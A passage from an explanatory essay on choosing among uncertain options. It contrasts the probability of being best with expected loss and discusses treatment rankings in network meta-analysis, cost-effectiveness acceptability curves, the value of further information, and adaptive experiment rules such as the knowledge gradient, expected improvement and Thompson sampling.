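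Science 2.0's *The Game of the Three Spin Wheels* describes a similar set of wheels, in which the wheel that does best in two-way games wins only 30.21% of three-way games and the one that does worst wins 36.39%. High scores matter more against two opponents, because a middling score often beats one but seldom both.

Choosing by the probability of being best also makes the choice depend on rejected options. Someone who chose this way would pick C from all three wheels, but would switch to B if A were unavailable and to A if B were unavailable, although C had not changed. An option's posterior mean doesn't depend on what else is available, so someone who minimises expected loss never switches in this way.

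Independent normal posteriors cannot produce a circle, because the option with the higher mean in a pair always has more than an even chance of being the better of the two, so the pairs follow the order of the means. This argument works only for pairs, because the chance of beating several rivals at once also depends on each posterior's spread. That is why the normal options in the earlier table still had the wrong order.

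Skewed posteriors can separate the two criteria even when there are only two options. Suppose an old treatment is known to succeed in 9% of cases, and a new one has failed in all eight of its trials. With a flat prior, the posterior for the new treatment is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%. The probability that its success rate exceeds 9% is 0.91⁹, or 0.43. The new treatment has the higher posterior mean, but the old one is more likely to be better. (The flat prior is what keeps the estimate as high as 10% after eight failures.)

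### Rankings that favour poorly studied treatments

Medical reviewers face the same problem when they rank treatments from published trials. A network meta-analysis combines trials of different pairs of treatments and estimates how every treatment compares with every other, including pairs that no trial tested directly. Some treatments may have dozens of trials and others only one or two, so the posteriors for the less-studied treatments can be far wider.

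*Producing treatment hierarchies in network meta-analysis using probabilistic models and treatment-choice criteria* (Evrenoglou, Nikolakopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of published network meta-analyses include some ranking. Until recently, they probably ranked treatments most often by the probability of being best. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* advises against ranking by this probability alone, because it can favour treatments with little evidence. Evrenoglou and colleagues cite a simulation by Kibret and colleagues in which the ranking probability of the treatment with the fewest studies tended to be too high.

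Their main example is a network of 179 trials of 18 antidepressants. Vortioxetine had the largest estimated benefit and the least precise estimate, and it ranked clearly first by probability of being best. But the 95% interval for its rank ran from 1st to 15th, compared with 1st to 10th for escitalopram. A risk-neutral doctor who cared only about this outcome could still have chosen vortioxetine for its estimated benefit, but it would have been a mistake to treat its first place as well established.

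The criteria conflict more clearly in *Exercise Interventions for PTSD*, a 2026 review. Resistance exercise had a 47.9% probability of ranking first, compared with 40.4% for yoga, but yoga had the better average rank. The estimate for resistance exercise was particularly imprecise. When the reviewers defined the network more broadly, a different type of exercise came first.

An option that is clearly the most likely to be best may still have little practical advantage. In *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments*, one clot-dissolving treatment has a 51.7% probability of being the most effective at preventing deaths, and the next two have 21.5% and 18.3%. The estimated effects of the three are so similar that the differences are unlikely to matter to patients.

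Many reviewers now use SUCRA, the surface under the cumulative ranking curve. A treatment's SUCRA is the average share of its rivals that it beats, which equals the average of its probabilities of beating each rival. *Ranking treatments in frequentist network meta-analysis works without resampling methods* offers a close equivalent, the P-score, which reviewers can calculate without simulation.

For the three normal options above, SUCRA is 0.54 for A and 0.48 for each rival, so it ranks A first. A wide posterior has a harder time gaining an advantage under SUCRA, because a small chance of beating every rival at once counts no more than the same chance of beating each one separately. But SUCRA still ignores how much better or worse one option is than another. In Jackson's case it is 0.5 for all three drugs, so it would give Jill no reason to avoid the two that might kill. Drug A always beats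 one rival and loses to the other, while B and C each have an even chance of beating both or losing to both.

Chiocchia, White and Salanti (2022), in *The complexity underlying treatment rankings*, argue that different ranking measures answer different questions, so a disagreement between them doesn't make one of them wrong. They want reviewers to state their question in advance, and they warn that the top-ranked treatment may not be the best clinical choice. This is a fair defence of the measures as descriptions, but a committee that has to recommend a treatment still needs to know which question to ask.

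In *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025) reanalysed ten networks behind guidelines from NICE, which issues treatment guidance in England. They first used posterior means to recommend every treatment that was at least as good as a standard one and close enough to the best. They then took the same number of treatments from the top of each ranking. SUCRA, which is based on average rank, gave the same recommendations in all ten cases, but the probability of being best did so in only six. With real data, then, the average rank often leads to similar decisions to the posterior mean, and the probability of being best is less reliable.

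### Acceptability curves

A health service also has to consider what a treatment costs. Economists combine the cost and the health gain in one number,

net benefit = λ × health gain − cost,

where λ is the amount the service will pay for one extra year of life in full health, called a quality-adjusted life year or QALY. People disagree about the right value of λ. A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve therefore shows, for a range of values, the probability that an option has the highest net benefit. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* calls it the most widely used way to present uncertainty in these analyses.

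The curve can point to the wrong option even when there are only two. Suppose a new treatment costs £1,000 more per patient than usual care. It has a 60% chance of adding 0.04 QALYs per patient and a 40% chance of adding 0.2. If λ is £20,000, its net benefit relative to usual care is either −£200 or £3,000 per patient. Its probability of being cost-effective is only 40%, but its average net benefit is £1,080. For every λ between about £9,600 and £25,000, usual care is more likely to be cost-effective, but the new treatment has the higher expected net benefit.

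Economists therefore often add an acceptability frontier, which shows, at each λ, the probability that the option with the highest expected net benefit is the best. In the example, the frontier would show 40% at £20,000, so the health service could see both which option to adopt and how uncertain that choice is. The two criteria can also agree. In a study of seven approaches to varicose veins, *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve* finds that one therapy had both the highest expected net benefit and the highest probability of being best, 54%, at £20,000 per QALY.

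When there are many options, each can have a low probability of being best. Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, reanalysed a comparison of 37 breast cancer prevention strategies, nearly all of which were screening schedules. One strategy on the frontier had less than a 20% probability of being cost-effective. The figure is low partly because the probability is divided among several similar schedules, so it does not necessarily justify rejecting the strategy. An earlier comparison of 108 schedules for lung cancer patients was hard to interpret for the same reason.

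Wolff and colleagues prefer curves of expected loss, which remain readable with 108 strategies. Adding a near copy of an option can halve the original's probability of being best while hardly changing its expected loss. Wolff and colleagues also propose a heat map that combines the two measures for people who want to see both. The economist Karl Claxton goes further and argues that the probability should affect only whether a health service pays for more research, not which option it adopts.

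### When the probability is a sound guide

The probability of being best is the right measure when all mistakes are equally bad. If every wrong choice causes the same loss L, an option with probability p of being best has an expected loss of L(1 − p), so the best choice is the option with the highest p. If a mechanic must order one of five parts to repair a machine and will lose a day if it's the wrong one, the mechanic should order the part most likely to be at fault.

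The probability of being best also ranks options correctly when their posteriors are independent and have the same shape and width, because then only the means differ. Evrenoglou and colleagues found a case close to this in a network of five types of blood pressure drug and a placebo, where the standard errors ranged only from 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.07 to 0.33 for the antidepressants. All five ranking methods, including the probability of being best, put the same type of drug first for avoiding diabetes.

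Sometimes only first place pays. Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, consider a fund manager who wants the portfolio with the higher return. Portfolio A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 5/9. A manager who earns a bonus only for beating a rival should choose whichever portfolio is more likely to win that particular comparison, even though the choices run in a circle. For the manager, the probability of winning already is the expected payoff. The clients care about the size of the return, so a bonus of this kind can lead the manager to choose a portfolio that is worse for them. (The prize here goes to the highest single return, not the highest average.)

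A very high probability of being best also limits an option's expected loss when the possible losses are bounded. The expected loss is at most 1 − p times the largest possible shortfall. For the success rates in Kasy and Sautmann's correction, that shortfall is at most 1, so the cap is 1 − p. In Jackson's case it is 150, the difference between a cure and death. If Jill were 99% sure that B was the cure, its expected loss would be 1.5, well below the 10 from drug A. A moderate probability does not guarantee a small expected loss, although the loss was small in Odisha.

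Another approach is to compute the probability that an option is close enough to the best. If a shortfall of up to 0.10 doesn't matter, this probability is about 0.75 for A and 0.70 for each of B and C, so A now comes first among the three normal options. Evrenoglou and colleagues likewise rank treatments by how often they show a worthwhile advantage over others. In the antidepressant network, they treated differences with odds ratios between 0.83 and 1.20 as too small to matter, and counted a comparison as a tie if the estimate fell in that range or its confidence interval extended beyond both ends. Only 32% of the comparisons then favoured one drug over the other. Escitalopram came first by this standard, but vortioxetine came first when the standard for a worthwhile difference was stricter.

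Requiring a minimum difference still divides results into two groups and ignores how large the differences are within each group. Ades and colleagues describe three treatments with average benefits of 1, 2 and 3. The estimate for the first is almost exact, and the other two have standard deviations equal to half their means. The probability of any benefit is practically 1 for the first treatment and 0.977 for the other two, so ranking by this probability puts the weakest treatment first. This ranking favours the treatment with the most precise estimate, whereas ranking by the probability of being best tends to favour treatments with imprecise estimates.

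Switching costs can justify requiring a high probability of superiority before replacing an existing option. Suppose the new option's advantage has a normal posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, and switching costs k in the same units. Switching is worthwhile when m exceeds k, or equivalently when the probability of superiority exceeds Φ(k/s). If k and s are both 0.02, this threshold is 0.84. After four times as many trials, s is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.977. A fixed threshold of 0.95 amounts to a switching cost of 1.645s, which shrinks as data accumulate even though the real cost is unchanged. Subtracting the real cost from the new option's mean, as with the maintenance of a web page, avoids this problem.

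Risk aversion is another reason for caution. Ades and colleagues note that a national agency making many decisions can expect good and bad luck to average out, while a patient making one decision can't. They suggest taking a treatment's average advantage over the standard treatment and subtracting the expected loss from cases where the standard turns out to be better. If the average advantage is 1, a standard deviation of 2.3 cuts the adjusted value to about one half, and a standard deviation of 3.6 cuts it to about zero. Since the average already includes the bad cases once, the adjustment counts each unit of loss twice and each unit of gain once. This double weight is a judgement about how much worse losses are than equal gains, and another patient might reasonably choose a different weight. In the ten NICE networks, the adjustment removed at most three treatments from the list that expected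 value alone would recommend.

A cautious patient may therefore want a high probability that a new treatment beats the standard one. The same caution is a reason not to choose the treatment most likely to be best of all, since limited evidence about a treatment can make that probability high. Among the three normal options, such a patient would choose A, and might still choose it if its mean were 0.48.

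## Paying for another trial: what further evidence is worth

A health service treats thousands of people, so it has less reason for caution than a single patient. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that the service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit without waiting for its advantage to be statistically significant, and should decide separately whether more research is worth the cost.

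In the earlier example of a treatment that costs £1,000 more than usual care, the average net benefit at £20,000 per QALY was £1,080 per patient, so the service should adopt the treatment. If it waited for a 95% probability that the treatment is best, it would lose an average of £1,080 in net benefit for every patient given usual care in the meantime.

More research could still help. If the service could learn which treatment is better before choosing, it would keep usual care in the 60% of cases where the new treatment is worse, saving £200 per patient in those cases. That knowledge is therefore worth 0.6 × £200, or £120 per patient.

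Health economists call this figure the expected value of perfect information. It equals the expected loss from the option the service would otherwise adopt. Real studies only reduce uncertainty, so *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) also defines the expected value of sample information, the average improvement in the decision from a study of a given size and design. Subtracting the study's cost, including what participants lose by getting the worse treatment, gives its expected net benefit.

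Information is most valuable when the options' expected net benefits are closest. In the example, the two treatments have equal expected net benefit at about £9,600 per QALY, where perfect information is worth £369 per patient. It is worth nothing below £5,000 or above £25,000, because there is no doubt about which treatment is better at those values.

### From one patient to everyone who will be treated

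One study can inform the treatment of many patients, so analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients the study could affect. *Image-guided navigation for locally advanced primary and locally recurrent rectal cancer* does this for a new aid to surgery in the Netherlands, where about 1,384 patients a year develop the locally advanced form of the cancer. The analysis counts ten years of patients and discounts later ones by 4% a year, which makes the 13,840 patients equivalent to about 11,200 treated today. A value of £120 per patient would then come to about £1.3 million in total, the most that any study could be worth.

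The number of people affected matters outside medicine too. In Odisha, the expected loss from adopting the leading type of call was at most 1.6 enrolments per 1,000 farmers. Perfect information would therefore add at most 16 enrolments if PxD had 10,000 farmers left to call, and at most 1,600 if it had a million.

An analysis can also show which uncertainties are worth studying. *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* examines the repair of a complex aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the main artery, from inside the blood vessel. At £20,000 per QALY, the procedure is unlikely to be cost-effective for the British health service, but perfect information would be worth £11.2 million over ten years. Uncertainty about deaths from surgery accounts for 92% of this value, and uncertainty about the procedure's cost for the rest. A study that recorded only these deaths could therefore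 provide most of the value without following patients for years.

A large value of perfect information doesn't prove that research is worthwhile, because it is only an upper limit on what the research could be worth. *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder* concludes that research is worthwhile from values of £98 million in one analysis and £40 million in another. To justify a particular study, the researchers would also need to know how much of the uncertainty it would remove and what it would cost.

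Claxton's two decisions are separate only if the service can reverse the first one cheaply. Suppose a £1 million machine is equally likely to bring a hospital benefits worth £3 million or nothing. Buying it now has an expected net benefit of £0.5 million. If the hospital waits for a study that settles the question, and loses a tenth of the possible benefits by waiting, the expected net benefit is 0.5 × (£2.7 million − £1 million), or £0.85 million before paying for the study. Waiting is better if the study costs less than £0.35 million. But if the hospital could return a useless machine for a full refund, buying now and using the machine while the study runs would be worth £1 million before paying for the study, so the hospital should not wait.

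Fenwick and colleagues describe two policies for such cases. A service can approve a treatment for everyone while research continues, or fund it only for patients in the study. The second policy avoids costs that the service cannot recover, but patients outside the study may miss a better treatment.

### Why free evidence does no harm on average

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School developed the concepts of the value of perfect information and the value of sample information in their 1961 book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free evidence can never lower the expected value of a decision.

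Let a\* be the option that someone would choose without the evidence. After seeing a result y, they can still choose a\*, so the best option given y is at least as good as a\* given y:

max over a of E[value of a | y] ≥ E[value of a\* | y].

Averaging both sides over the possible results gives the theorem. The left side becomes the expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side becomes the expected value of choosing a\* now. They are equal only if no possible result would make another option strictly better than a\*.

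In the earlier example, treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B's success rate has a flat prior. One trial of B is worth 0.033 extra successes per later patient, and perfect information about B would be worth 0.08. A single trial can mislead, since B might succeed once even if its true rate is only 30%, but Good's theorem is about the average over everything that might happen, weighted by the prior.

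The theorem also assumes that the evidence costs nothing, that collecting it doesn't change the options or their payoffs, and that the person will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the option with the highest expected value. If an insurer also sees the result of a free genetic test, for example, the patient may lose the chance to buy affordable insurance.

The last assumption excludes some of the decision rules discussed earlier. Suppose Jill, Jackson's doctor, gives the safe drug A unless one of the other two drugs is more than 50% likely to be the best. Without evidence, she gives A, which is worth 40. Then a colleague who is right 60% of the time tells her that B is the cure. Under her rule she gives B, whose expected value is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. The free advice has lowered her patient's expected value from 40 to −10, because she chose by the probability of being best instead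 of by expected value.

Good pointed out in 1974 that someone whose beliefs differ from the decision maker's may reasonably expect new evidence to do harm. Suppose treatment A is known to succeed 60% of the time. A pharmacist knows that treatment B succeeds 55% of the time, but the doctor has a flat prior on B's success rate. A single trial of B has a 0.55 probability of succeeding and persuading the doctor to switch to B, which would lower each later patient's chance of success by 0.05. The pharmacist therefore expects the trial to lower that chance by 0.0275 on average, while the doctor expects it to raise it by 0.033.

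### The same probability with very different stakes

When two options have normal posteriors, the expected-loss formula directly gives the value of perfect information. Let the leader's advantage have mean m and standard deviation s.

Finding the value of n further measurements takes one more step. Each measures the difference between the options with a standard deviation of σ. The measurements will move the posterior mean of the advantage, but nobody knows yet in which direction. Seen from today, the new posterior mean is normally distributed around m with standard deviation

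s̃ = s²/√(s² + σ²/n).

The decision changes only if the new posterior mean falls below zero. The value of the measurements is therefore given by the expected-loss formula with s̃ in place of s:

s̃[φ(m/s̃) − (m/s̃)Φ(−m/s̃)].

As n grows, s̃ approaches s and the value approaches that of perfect information. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) derive an equivalent formula for a company deciding whether to adopt an innovation.

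The table applies the formulas to three comparisons in the same units, with σ = 100.

| Leader's advantage, m | Standard deviation, s | Probability that the leader is better | Value of perfect information | Value of one measurement | Value of 10,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | practically 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.0035 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
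| 164.5 | 100 | 0.95 | 2.1 | 0.24 | 2.1 |

The leader is equally likely to be best in the first two comparisons, but perfect information is worth 100 times as much in the first. In the third, the leader's probability of being best has reached the usual 0.95 threshold, yet perfect information is worth six times as much as in the first. A single measurement in the third comparison is worth about as much as 10,000 in the first. Spending research money where the winner is least certain would therefore fund the wrong comparisons.

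These values also suggest that an experimenter should continue as long as some affordable number of further trials is worth more than it costs, and otherwise adopt the leader, whatever its probability of being best.

### Choosing the next trial by its value

We can use the same reasoning to choose which option to try next. The knowledge-gradient rule is to calculate how much one trial of each option would improve the final choice on average, then try the option with the largest improvement.

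*Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) derives the rule from the problem of planning a whole experiment. The only reward comes at the end, when the experimenter adopts the option with the highest posterior mean. That mean equals today's highest posterior mean plus the change in the highest mean from each trial. Planning all the trials together is usually too complicated to compute, so the rule maximises only the expected change from the next one. This is the best choice when only one trial remains.

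For normal results, let option i have posterior standard deviation sᵢ, and let dᵢ be the distance between its posterior mean and the highest posterior mean among the other options. One trial will move its posterior mean by a random amount with standard deviation

s̃ᵢ = sᵢ²/√(sᵢ² + σ²),

and the expected-loss formula, with dᵢ and s̃ᵢ in place of m and s, gives the value of the trial.

A trial can be useful in two ways. It can raise a trailing option's estimated value above the leader's, or it can lower the leader's estimated value below the runner-up's.

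Suppose the leader has a posterior mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, its rival has a mean of 9 with a standard deviation of 3, and single results have a standard deviation of 4. A trial of the rival would change its posterior mean by an amount with a standard deviation of 9/√25 = 1.8, so the trial is worth 0.33. For a trial of the leader, that standard deviation is only 0.24, far less than the gap of 1 between the two means, so the trial is worth about one millionth. The rule therefore selects the rival. Perfect information about both options would be worth 0.82, so one trial of the rival provides 40% of that value.

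With only two options and equally variable results, d is the same for both, so the rule always selects the option with the wider posterior. If the priors are also the same, this is the option with fewer trials, so the rule keeps the numbers of trials equal.

### One trial may be worth nothing when many are worth a lot

The rule's weakness is that it accounts for the value of only the next trial. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, showed that a further trial is sometimes worth at least as much as the one before.

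For B, the treatment with the flat prior, planning one trial is worth 0.033 per later patient, two trials 0.05, three still 0.05, and four 0.06. The third trial adds nothing because its result alone can never improve the decision. After two successes, a failure lowers B's expected success rate only to 0.6, level with A's, and after one success and one failure, a success raises it only to 0.6. The third result becomes useful when combined with a fourth.

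The effect can be much larger. In the example with means of 10 and 9, suppose about 62 trials of the rival leave its mean at 9 and reduce its standard deviation to 0.5. The leader then has a 0.81 probability of being better, and perfect information is worth 0.11. The most valuable single trial, one more of the leader, is worth about 0.000001. But 48 more trials of the leader are worth 0.053 together, or 0.0011 each. If each trial cost 0.0005, an experimenter who looked only one trial ahead would stop too soon.

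Azevedo and colleagues consider a company that can test an innovation in up to 1,000 of its business units. The company expects the innovation to reduce revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the result from a single unit has a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing in one unit is worth less than a ten-billionth of a point of revenue, while testing in 110 units is worth 0.27 points. If testing costs 0.001 points per unit, 110 is the best number of units to test, with a net gain of 0.16 points.

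A conventional calculation would call for 890 units, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% gain. The company would then lose about half a percent of revenue on average, because such a large test costs more than the decision is worth. After a test in 110 units, the best threshold for adopting the innovation is an estimated gain of 0.57 standard errors, whereas a one-sided 5% test requires 1.645. If testing cost a tenth as much, the best number of units would be 430, and the conventional plan would come fairly close to the best result.

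Frazier and Powell's remedy is to consider several trials of an option at once. For each option, the rule finds the number of trials that gives the highest average value per trial, then tries the option with the highest such average. In the business example, the average peaks at just under 40 units, at about 0.0035 points per unit, more than three times the cost of a unit.

They also found that when many options look identical at the start, an experimenter may do better to ignore some of them. Suppose there are 50 options whose means have independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 1, single results have a standard deviation of 10, and there is money for 100 trials. Trying every option twice raises the expected mean of the adopted option by 0.31, while choosing five options at random and trying each 20 times raises it by 0.48. With only two trials per option, the highest average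 comes mostly from luck.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this kind in 1984. Under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin, because it is too weak to change the decision. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* notes that their proof excluded most of the models economists use, and gives conditions that cover more cases. The result requires one option to be ahead at the start. If two options have equal posterior means, the value of information is about 0.4s̃. For small experiments, this grows with the square root of the number of trials, so the first trial is the most valuable.

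Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the increasing returns come from how economists measure the amount of information, and that a more natural measure gives diminishing returns. This may be right as theory, but an experimenter pays for trials, so budgeting depends on the value per trial.

Looking one trial ahead is easier to defend when each further trial is worth less than the one before. Wang and Powell (2016) assumed such diminishing returns to derive the first guarantee for the knowledge-gradient rule over a limited number of trials.

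### Expected improvement and its repair

Expected improvement, a popular rule in engineering and machine learning, calculates for each option the average amount by which its true mean might exceed the leader's current posterior mean. It treats that posterior mean as a fixed target and ignores how much a single trial can reveal.

For a trailing option, the value comes from the knowledge-gradient formula with sᵢ in place of s̃ᵢ. For the leader, d is zero and the value is about 0.4 times its standard deviation. The rule is wrong for the leader because it counts learning that the leader is even better than it looked as an improvement, although that would not change the decision.

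In the earlier example, the leader has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the rival has mean 9 and standard deviation 0.5. The expected improvement is 0.40 for the leader and 0.0042 for the rival. If the leader's estimated mean stayed the same, the expected-improvement rule would try the leader about 140,000 times before returning to the rival, while the knowledge-gradient rule would return after 48 trials.

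Russo found that under expected improvement, the posterior probability of a wrong winner shrinks only polynomially, as a power of the number of trials n. A rough calculation gives the power. After many trials, the leader's expected improvement is about 0.4σ/√n. The rule returns to a rival only when the rival's expected improvement is at least as large, and the rival's expected improvement shrinks at about the same rate as its probability of being better. This probability therefore falls roughly as 1/√n. Cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many trials, compared with ten times as many under Thompson sampling.

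Qin, Klabjan and Russo (2017), in *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm*, repaired the rule with the top-two idea. Half the time, the new rule tries the option with the highest expected improvement, and otherwise it tries the challenger with the highest expected improvement over that option. This second comparison includes the uncertainty about the leader, which the original values ignore, so taking the two options with the highest original values would not be enough. If the first option is j, the value of challenger i is the average amount by which i's mean exceeds j's under the posterior. With independent posteriors, the standard deviation in the formula becomes √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²).

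Qin and colleagues proved that this rule has the same long-run guarantee as the other top-two rules when results are normally distributed and the options have different means. They also tested it in simulations with five options, where each result had a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average number of trials needed for some option to reach a stated probability of being best.

| True means | Expected improvement, to 0.95 | Repaired rule, to 0.95 | Knowledge gradient, to 0.9999 | Repaired rule, to 0.9999 |
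|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 239 | 15 | 76 | 62 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 385 | 17 | 81 | 67 |
| 2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1,525 | 24 | 87 | 76 |

The repair made the rule 16 to 63 times faster at reaching 0.95. The knowledge-gradient rule needed only 14% to 22% more trials than the repaired rule to reach 0.9999.

Yang and colleagues explain why the knowledge-gradient rule does worse in the long run. Once an option has had many trials, one more moves its posterior mean by about σ divided by the number of trials so far. If all the options' results are equally variable, the rule therefore gives each rival a share of trials inversely proportional to its gap from the best option, and gives the best option the same share as its closest rival. In the earlier example with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, the best option, the closer rival and the more distant rival get 40%, 40% and 20% of trials, compared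 with 50%, 43% and 7% under top-two sampling. The more distant rival gets too many trials, so the experiment needs about 16% more in total than with top-two sampling to reach the same very small probability of a wrong winner.

Their improved version picks the trial that most increases an approximate probability of choosing the best option. For normally distributed results, it reaches the fastest possible long-run rate. But it counts every wrong choice equally, so when two options are almost equally good, it spends most of its trials on telling them apart, even if picking the worse one would make little difference. The original rule values a trial by how much it improves the mean of the option adopted, which is closer to what someone with few trials and a real decision to make would want.

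### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with many ideas has to decide how many to test and how thoroughly to test each one. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied a company that can adopt every idea that seems to help, so the ideas compete only for users to test them on. They found that the best plan depends on how often ideas are exceptionally good or bad.

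Suppose that the probability of a true effect larger than x falls like 1/x^α for large x. A small α means "fat tails", where rare ideas have enormous effects. The preliminary version of the paper, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), gives a simple argument for why α matters. A small test has a large standard error, σ/√n, so it can reliably detect only effects several times that size. Adding up the gains from these large effects shows that a small test of n users is worth an amount proportional to

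n^((α−1)/2).

The exponent is 1 when α = 3, so dividing users among more ideas raises the total value when α is below 3 and lowers it when α is above 3. If α = 2, the value grows with √n, so dividing the same users among four ideas instead of one gives 4 × √(1/4) = 2 times the value. If α = 4, the value grows with n^1.5, and the same division gives half the value. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which tails are thin enough and users scarce enough that the company should put all its users into one test.

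This argument applies to small tests of ideas that are harmful on average, which the company would therefore reject without evidence. In very large tests, adding users always brings diminishing returns, whatever the shape of the tails. At that size, the company is uncertain only about ideas with effects close to zero, and mistakes about those matter little.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tails from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Their estimate of α was between 1 and 2, well below the dividing line. The average test used around 20 million users, and they concluded that Bing should test more ideas with fewer users each. Bing could run 20% more experiments just by no longer screening out ideas before the test.

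The estimate depends heavily on a few extreme results, which are also the most likely to come from technical faults. For example, a fault that slows down one version of a page can make a harmless idea look disastrous. Azevedo and colleagues limited their data to similar kinds of experiment to reduce such problems, and they warn against applying the result to newer products or to anti-poverty policies.

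They also assume that the company itself decides what to test. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) considers an employee who knows more about an idea than the company does and decides whether to run a costly test. The employee's pay depends on how the launch seems to turn out, so a test can be worth more or less to the employee than to the company. The company may therefore also need a contract that makes the employee want to follow the plan that is best for the company.

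## Nearly equal options: declaring no winner, or accepting one that is good enough

When two options are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the experimenter picks, but the probability of superiority may not reveal this. Suppose a company shows two pages with exactly the same conversion rate to equal numbers of visitors. With a flat prior and plenty of data, the probability that page A is better is Φ(z), where z is the observed difference divided by its standard error. Since the true difference is zero, z is a standard normal variable. It falls below any value x with probability Φ(x), so Φ(z) is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. (One-sided p-values spread out evenly for the same reason.)

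In a large set of such tests, 10% end with a probability above 0.9 that A is better, and another 10% end with one above 0.9 that B is. These percentages would be the same with a hundred times as many visitors, because the observed difference and its standard error would both shrink to a tenth. The expected loss would also shrink to a tenth, so unlike the probability, it reflects that the choice matters less as the number of visitors grows.

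### Thompson sampling with identical options

Thompson sampling assigns trials according to this unstable probability, so each option's share of trials is unstable too. *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Kalvit and Zeevi, 2021) works out two extreme cases with flat priors. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of trials the two options have had so far.

If every trial fails, then after n₁ trials of option 1 and n₂ of option 2, the next trial goes to option 1 with probability (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). The option with fewer trials has fewer failures, so it is more likely to get the next one, and each option's share of the trials approaches one half.

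If every trial succeeds, the probability that option 1 is best is (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2), so the option with more trials has the higher probability. If trials are assigned according to these probabilities, the option tried first gets the second trial with probability 2/3. After two trials, the splits 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2 therefore each have probability 1/3. All possible splits remain equally likely as trials continue, so after 10,000 trials option 1 is as likely to have had 12 of them as 5,000.

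For success rates between these extremes, Kalvit and Zeevi simulated 20,000 experiments of 10,000 trials each. Each option's share of the trials was close to one half when success was very rare, but the shares soon spread out as the success rate rose, and in some experiments one option received nearly all the trials.

Nobody loses anything during such an experiment, because the options are identical. But a trial of two similar vaccines may end with very little data on one of them, and a platform that assigns jobs this way may give one of two equally good workers almost all the work. The usual confidence intervals can also mislead, because they are calculated as if the sample sizes didn't depend on the results.

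An upper-confidence-bound rule avoids the problem. It adds an allowance to each option's average, larger for options with fewer trials, and tries the option with the highest total. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that when two options are identical, each one's share of the trials approaches one half, though very slowly. Exploration sampling and top-two sampling with a fair coin also avoid the problem when there are only two options, because their target is always an equal split.

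*Diffusion Asymptotics for Sequential Experiments* (Wager and Xu, 2022) studies nearly equal options by letting the gap between them shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of trials n grows, so that telling them apart stays equally hard. For example, if single results have a standard deviation of 1 and trials are divided equally between two options, a gap of 0.01 is half a standard error after 10,000 trials, and so is a gap of 0.005 after 40,000.

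At this scale, they found that Thompson sampling has low in-trial regret if its prior is vague. In their calculations for two options, a vaguer prior gave lower regret at every gap they tried, so even someone who knows roughly how large the gap is may get lower regret by leaving that knowledge out of the prior. But a vague prior also makes Thompson sampling unstable. When only one option's mean is unknown, the chance of trying the better option can swing between very high and very low, even if the gap is fairly large. A rule that responds more smoothly to the data avoids these swings but is too slow to abandon a clearly worse option.

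### Why near ties cause most wrong choices

For any fixed set of different means, a good rule makes the probability of a wrong choice shrink exponentially with the number of trials. A company that runs many tests may want to know how often it will choose wrongly overall, and that rate can fall much more slowly. In *Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, Atsidakou, Katariya and colleagues (2022) averaged the probability of a wrong choice over problems drawn from a normal prior. They proved that this average is at most of order 1/√T after T trials for a rule that repeatedly drops the half of the options with the lowest posterior means. They also proved that no rule can do much better with two options.

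The two results are compatible because, however large T is, some problems drawn from the prior have gaps too small to resolve in T trials, and these problems cause nearly all the errors.

Let κ be the prior density of near ties, so that the two best means lie within a small distance ε of each other with probability about κε. For two options with independent standard normal priors, κ = 1/√π, or 0.56. If single results have a standard deviation of 1 and each option gets half the trials, the standard error of the difference is 2/√T, and a problem with gap g ends in a wrong choice with probability about Φ(−g√T/2). Multiplying by κ and adding up over all gaps gives

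chance of a wrong choice ≈ √(2/π) × κ/√T.

To get final regret, multiply by g before adding up:

final regret ≈ κ/T.

The second quantity shrinks faster because more trials make wrong choices both rarer and cheaper.

| Trials | Chance of a wrong choice | Average loss from a wrong choice | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5% | 0.12 | 0.0056 |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 0.012 | 0.000056 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.045% | 0.0012 | 0.00000056 |

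With 10,000 trials, about 98% of the wrong choices come from the 2.3% of problems where the gap between the two options is below 0.04. A typical wrong choice loses about a ninetieth of the average gap, which is 1.13.

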